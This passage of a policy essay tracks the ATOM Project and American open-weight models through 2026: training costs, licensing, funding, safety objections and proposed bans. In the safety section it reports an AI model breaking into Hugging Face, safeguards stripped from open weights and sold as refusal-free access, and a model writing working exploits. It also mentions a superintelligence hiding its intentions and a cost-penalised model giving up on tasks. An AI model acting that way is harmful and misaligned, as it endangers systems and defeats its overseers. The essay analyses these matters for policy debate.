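Those four weeks amount to about 7 million GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek V3's final training run used, and on much faster chips. At $2 an hour they would cost $14 million, but GB300s rent for more than $2. DeepSeek's report lists only about 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, although that excludes the work on the R1 models from which V3 learned to reason. Reflection also needed as many as 883,006 virtual CPUs to run the environments in which Beam was trained. Cost estimates from 2025, in which pretraining made up most of the total, are already out of date.

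Beam also shows that 10,000 GPUs do not guarantee a leading model. Amazon measured it at 42.0 on the coding test DeepSWE, little more than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. But Beam was Reflection's first model, and Reflection was selling efficiency more than ability, so the score is weak evidence of what such a laboratory could do in its third or fourth year.

American releases have met the memo's targets for model size and number of laboratories. Trinity Large, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the first Inkling all appeared within twelve months of the launch, but none was the best open model in the world. The strongest American models came later, and Ergo, sixteen months after the launch, still trailed Kimi. The largest shortfall is in openness, as no American developer has released a fully open model that meets the memo's size target. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and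 found none with the full information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection published how it carried out Beam's post-training. Researchers rarely get this information about large commercial models.

There is little evidence that the ATOM Project brought any of these models about. OpenAI must have trained gpt-oss well before the memo appeared, since it released the model the next day. Meta and Nvidia had published open models for years. In Amazon's case, Lambert himself pointed to customer demand. On the podcast, he and Brand discussed remarks by the company's chief executive, who had said that customers wanted a good open model under their own control and worried about depending on China in the long run.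 The memo makes the same arguments, but Amazon heard them from its customers. Lambert also said that Ergo "totally came out of nowhere", which suggests that he had not helped to arrange its release.

### Who will pay for the next models

A developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 lets any hosting company sell access to it without sharing the income. The host can charge less because it did not pay for the training. Meta and Amazon have addressed this in their licences. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms". According to Marshall, products built on the model must display its name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model as a service. Brand described the licence for Amazon's Ergo as combining revenue sharing with an acceptable-use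 policy, which he saw becoming more common. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls the licence more generous than its name suggests, but not open source.

Such terms give a company a reason to train the next model, but they rule out the permissive licences that the memo had asked for and that helped Chinese models spread. Lambert wanted to know whether the developers were actually earning money this way, because the answer would show whether American companies would keep releasing open models.

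Reflection has kept the permissive licence and hopes to compete on the cost of a finished task. In Marshall's hypothetical example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which costs 3 cents. A model at twice the price fixes the same bug for 2 cents if it uses only 10,000. Reflection penalised unnecessary tokens when it trained Beam. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, said that doing this naively produces a model that gives up on the task, since doing nothing uses the fewest tokens. A lower cost per task may attract customers to Beam, but another company can still host the model and keep the revenue.

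Chip makers and cloud companies have a different reason to pay. Nvidia sells more hardware when good models are free, and Amazon, which designs its own chips, can profit in the same way. Lambert called their behaviour reasonable and seemed surprised to see it. But such a company can change its mind. Amazon closed its AI research laboratory and laid off staff in July 2026, less than five months before it released Ergo.

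Lambert has argued for a consortium in which several companies share the cost of open models. The $175 million a year cited above is a large bill for a start-up, but ten companies could cover it by paying $17.5 million each, less than Arcee spent on Trinity. A consortium would also survive losing one member more easily than an open model programme survives its only sponsor changing strategy. The main difficulty is that companies outside the consortium could download the same weights for free, so members would need some advantage in return, such as early access or a say in what the models are good at. Nvidia's coalition is probably the closest example so far, but it still depends on a single company.

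The problem was still unsolved at the end of November 2026, when Lambert wrote that many companies were converging on the business of post-training open models and running them for customers. He found the economics fragmented and could not tell who would fund the next generations of models.

### From Ai2 to Trillium Labs

In his farewell post Lambert wrote that fully open recipes for post-training were about as far behind the leading companies as they had ever been, and the gap was growing. He wanted to fix this but was not sure he would manage it that year. He had also come close to taking a job in industry. In June 2026 he became an adviser to Arcee, which raised a new funding round in September. In October he co-founded the non-profit Trillium Labs, with initial support from Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences. He is its executive director.

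Trillium's aim is narrower than the memo's. A recipe is everything another team needs to turn a base model into a useful assistant or agent: the data, the practice tasks, the code and the order in which to apply them. A small organisation can work on recipes using base models that others have paid to train. The questions Lambert considers neglected include how to build open practice environments, control the length of a model's reasoning and shape its character, and how the results of reinforcement learning change with scale.

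Even this may be expensive. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier was quickly moving out of reach for most researchers, as the first stage of training had by early 2023. He thought a lot of funding and commitment could solve the problem. He seems to be right about the cost, given Reflection's 7 million GPU-hours. Trillium can study parts of the process on smaller models, but the findings may not hold for large ones, and it would need far more money to reproduce a run like Beam's.

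Lambert now has more at stake in this debate than he did as a researcher at Ai2. He advises an American developer of open models, runs a non-profit that would gain from new funding for open post-training, and sells subscriptions to the newsletter in which he reports on both. These interests are unlikely to distort the download counts much, since others can check them against public data. His judgements about how much funding the field needs, and which part needs it most, are harder to check and closer to his own interests.

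## Objections to the project and the replies

Hardly anyone has published criticism of the ATOM Project itself. Most objections come from a wider debate about whether anyone should release powerful open-weight models, and they apply to the project because its goal is for American laboratories to release better ones.

The closest thing to a direct criticism comes from a signatory, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. In November 2026 the podcast host Jordan Schneider asked him why nobody had just spent a few billion dollars on an American open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek. Patel blamed a shortage of talent. He said most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a hundred start-ups share the rest. Lambert agreed completely in *Interconnects*.

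Patel's account is awkward for a memo built around 10,000 GPUs, and Reflection's middling first model, trained on slightly more chips than that, fits it. But early in 2026 Lambert had told Turing Post that Chinese labs had talent comparable to OpenAI's and mainly lacked computing power. Both may be right, since Moonshot has the researchers but needs chips, and some American start-ups have the opposite problem. Although chips are easier to buy than talent, the memo's case for concentrating resources applies as much to researchers as to GPUs.

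### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it, block an account or withdraw the model, as a company running a closed model can. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that users can remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort, and that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* says that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assume that attackers do not have the weights.

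The worry became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to help them prepare. It warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". By June, Uren (2026) thought the attempt to contain these capabilities was already over, as he wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

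Lambert replied within days, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He wrote that people had made similar predictions about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms had passed. He also argued that downloading such a model is much easier than running it. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 H100s, at roughly $10,000 a day. That would stop most teenagers, but a government or a profitable ransomware gang could easily afford it. An attacker also doesn't need to own the hardware, since by October at least two services were selling access to models with their refusals removed. Lambert conceded that cyber abuse might be a red line, beyond which releasing weights becomes "morally grey".

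In the autumn Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. His evidence was that he saw little public sign of new harm more than a month after the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached Mythos's level. "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, followed. On 30 October he largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that closed models were finding most of the vulnerabilities.

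A month without visible incidents is weak evidence that such models do no harm. Lambert himself thought hostile states had probably used them to extract information in secret, and the public would see little of that.

Florian Brand replies in *The Myth of unsafe Open Source AI* that closed models are hardly safe either. According to Lambert's (2026) summary in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Brand argues that people regularly get past closed models' guardrails, and that this caused real harm before the feared harm from open weights appeared. For example, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its limited private test. But Anthropic can cut off an intruder, which nobody can do once weights are on private computers.

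Supporters of open weights gained a better example in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that guardrails stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, and that an open-weight model helped the defense succeed. The case shows that a defender may need a model that does not refuse. Closed companies could meet part of that need by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders, without publishing any weights.

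Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts the safety objection and tries to address it with a staged release process. A limited group first uses the model through the company's servers. Access can then widen to vetted defenders who train the model further, to safety researchers who examine its internals, and to the public, whose use is monitored. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supports doing so. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach.

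Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, to see what help an attacker could get. These versions gave no more help with biological, chemical or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models did. This comparison is a sensible test for a model behind the open frontier. It gives much less guidance for a model at the frontier, the kind the ATOM Project calls for, because no equally capable open model exists to compare it with. The baseline also rises whenever a less careful developer releases a stronger open model.

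Thinking Machines also hopes to leave some dangerous abilities out of a model. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is in particular documents, and early research suggests that removing them from the training data makes a model worse at dangerous tasks without harming unrelated skills. This looks harder for hacking. Lambert guessed that most of Mythos's hacking ability could come from being extremely good at coding, which no developer will remove.

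Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligent AI turning against humanity, is neutral. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that open weights will probably be unsustainable, but he would not spend political effort on banning them now. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for a first incident would be too late. He thinks superintelligence is such a case, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking, by contrast, would do billions of dollars of damage and then provoke a ban.

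Alexander admits that this argument could fail for biology, because attacks are so rare that AI might become very dangerous before anyone tries a small one. Another gap in his argument is that a ban after the first disaster would stop the next release but leave the model that caused the disaster in circulation.

### Always behind, and short of money

The August memo asked for American open models at the frontier, but six months later Lambert no longer expected open models to get there. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) called a continuing lag of six to nine months by far the most likely outcome. He told Turing Post that open developers lag simply because they have fewer resources. Ai2 had spent millions of dollars on synthetic data for Olmo 3, while he put computing costs at the leading laboratories closer to billions.

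Lambert thinks open models matter most for two slower processes, research and the spread of AI through the world economy. He expects countries that want their own AI industry, and many businesses outside the richest nations, to start from open weights. Several companies also asked him for small, cheap models that could do one repetitive job inside a larger system. In *What comes next with open models*, from March 2026, he describes open models as a complement to strong closed ones.

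This is a retreat from the August memo, though not from the more modest July 2025 post. It weakens the argument about competition more than the one about research, since a scientist can still learn how a training method works from a model that is nine months behind. As Lambert says, closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, so their owners can charge for the newest abilities before anyone offers them free.

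Lambert also answers the safety objection by pointing to the delay between a closed model and its open equivalent. In April he called this delay a "total blessing" because it gives people time to watch the frontier while open models remain useful. A laboratory that met the memo's original target would remove the delay.

Lambert has no settled answer to the objection about money. In theory, competition among hosting companies should push the price of open models down towards the cost of the hardware. In November he wrote that this was still far off, because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity that hosts could charge high margins on scarce chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month, and Lambert thought the funding Huang had provided would very likely stop.

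### Why not use Chinese models?

An expensive American open-weight model may look unnecessary if Chinese ones are good and free. Many American companies already use the Chinese models. In June 2026, Lambert and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, pointed out in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that start-ups in coding, law and other fields use them every day because they cannot afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices.

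One reply is that some customers cannot use Chinese models. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* in 2025 that people vastly underestimate how many companies are in this position. According to Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to ban Chinese models for government agencies and contractors, which would increase the number of such customers. An American alternative would be useful to them even if the security fears proved groundless.

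Censorship is the best supported of the concerns in the memo, because anyone can ask a model about a forbidden subject and read the answer. It is also partly fixable, as Perplexity tried to show with R1-1776. The concern about backdoors rests on the possibility that they exist. Cotton wrote that they "may be embedded" in Chinese weights and that audits give limited assurance, while Lambert had called malicious behaviour very unlikely in the near term. In *Open Source and Regulation Are Both Dangerous*, ashrust points to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source program that carried a backdoor in 2024. This is a real precedent, but it comes from ordinary software, where people can read the code.

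In July 2025 Lambert stressed that nobody could prove a Chinese model safe, but the 2026 op-ed calls open-source AI the most secure path and quotes the programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow". That is true of source code, but nobody can find a planted flaw by reading billions of weights. The op-ed is more convincing when it says that a company can run a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone.

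Qwen's share of downloads and derivatives is good evidence of dependence on Chinese models. China cannot take back weights that Americans have already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones, and products built on open models need regular improvements. By December 2026 Lambert was more worried about Washington cutting off access. He said on his podcast that a single cyberattack could lead to a sudden ban on Chinese models.

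Critics of a national race have a point that research crosses borders. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* describes researchers in Boston refining a technique from Beijing within weeks, to everyone's benefit. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025) rejects open-source AI as a strategy for winning such a race and warns that openness in AI models is not the same as freedom. Lambert's case for American research capacity does not depend on a race, but his memo used one to win attention in Washington. Fear of China can lead a politician to seek both support for American open models and restrictions on Chinese ones, as Cotton does in his letter.

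### The bills and the threat of a ban

Congress was considering export controls on AI before the ATOM Project existed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) describes a bill that would have allowed, but not required, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, to restrict exports of certain AI systems. This power could have affected American open models in particular, because publishing weights on a public website makes them available abroad.

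Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 was much broader. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology from 180 days after enactment, according to the text quoted in *Bill proposed to outlaw downloading Chinese AI models*. TechInformed reported that it would stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, fines of $100 million. The bill also covered exports to China, which is hard to reconcile with publishing an American model for anyone to download. Congress passed neither bill.

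In June 2026, an executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Later that month, the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu wrote their op-ed in response and published it in Interconnects after several media outlets turned it down.

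On 12 July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. He thought a ban in one country would fail, because attackers could still get the weights elsewhere while law-abiding Americans lost them. He believed only a global agreement could limit open models, and he saw none coming. In the short term, he wanted an American company to release an equally capable open model so that the debate would no longer be about China alone, which made the ATOM Project's goal a way to protect open models politically.

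Moonshot announced Kimi K3 within days. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that Kimi had revived the effort. The options under discussion included trade blocklists, security warnings and another executive order. On 23 July, British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That finding weakened the case for emergency action.

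Industry mostly opposed a ban. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies backing a letter that Microsoft organised in support of open weights. Nvidia and Amazon signed it and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not sign.

### Anthropic, distillation and regulatory capture

Part of the July dispute was about how Moonshot built Kimi K3. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the company had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but the complaint was that Moonshot had broken the American laboratories' terms of service.

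Anthropic had been making similar accusations against Chinese companies in blog posts and letters to members of Congress. It said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Lambert calls the campaign regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. He says that Anthropic has shared little technical evidence and would gain commercially if the government banned the Chinese developers it accuses. He also thinks its claims conflict, because if its models are dangerous enough to justify banning open equivalents, it should be able to secure its own service against copying. He would leave enforcement to the laboratories.

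Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its accusations false. Lambert wrote in February that constant distillation probably explained a large part of how open models kept up, although he expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. It is also consistent to consider a model both dangerous and hard to protect, since a paying customer who copies its answers can look much like any other. Lambert's objection to the remedy is stronger, because shutting Chinese models out of the American market would harm thousands of users who copied nothing.

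The distillation bills were narrower than that. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, reports that four senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act on 5 August to deter foreign companies from extracting the abilities of American models. Hawley's bill, by contrast, would have punished people for downloading a Chinese model. OpenAI signed the July letter and published its own plans against distillation in November, which also suggests that the two issues are separable.

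### What the government had done by December

The administration's August framework was the opposite of what Lambert had predicted. Ramkumar (2026) reported that only makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would submit them for voluntary testing (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The framework left the question of Chinese models unresolved. One lobbyist told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

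The exemption did not bring the support the ATOM Project wanted. Later in August, the White House listed fifteen technologies critical to national security but left out open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. House committees were examining whether the country had an adequate open-weight strategy, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot quoted.

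By early December the government had not banned American or Chinese open-weight models. Americans could download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was well above Lambert's threshold. About five weeks of his six months remained. He was still worried, because Huang had been the movement's most powerful defender and because new state laws might come before national ones. He still considered a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model a matter of time.
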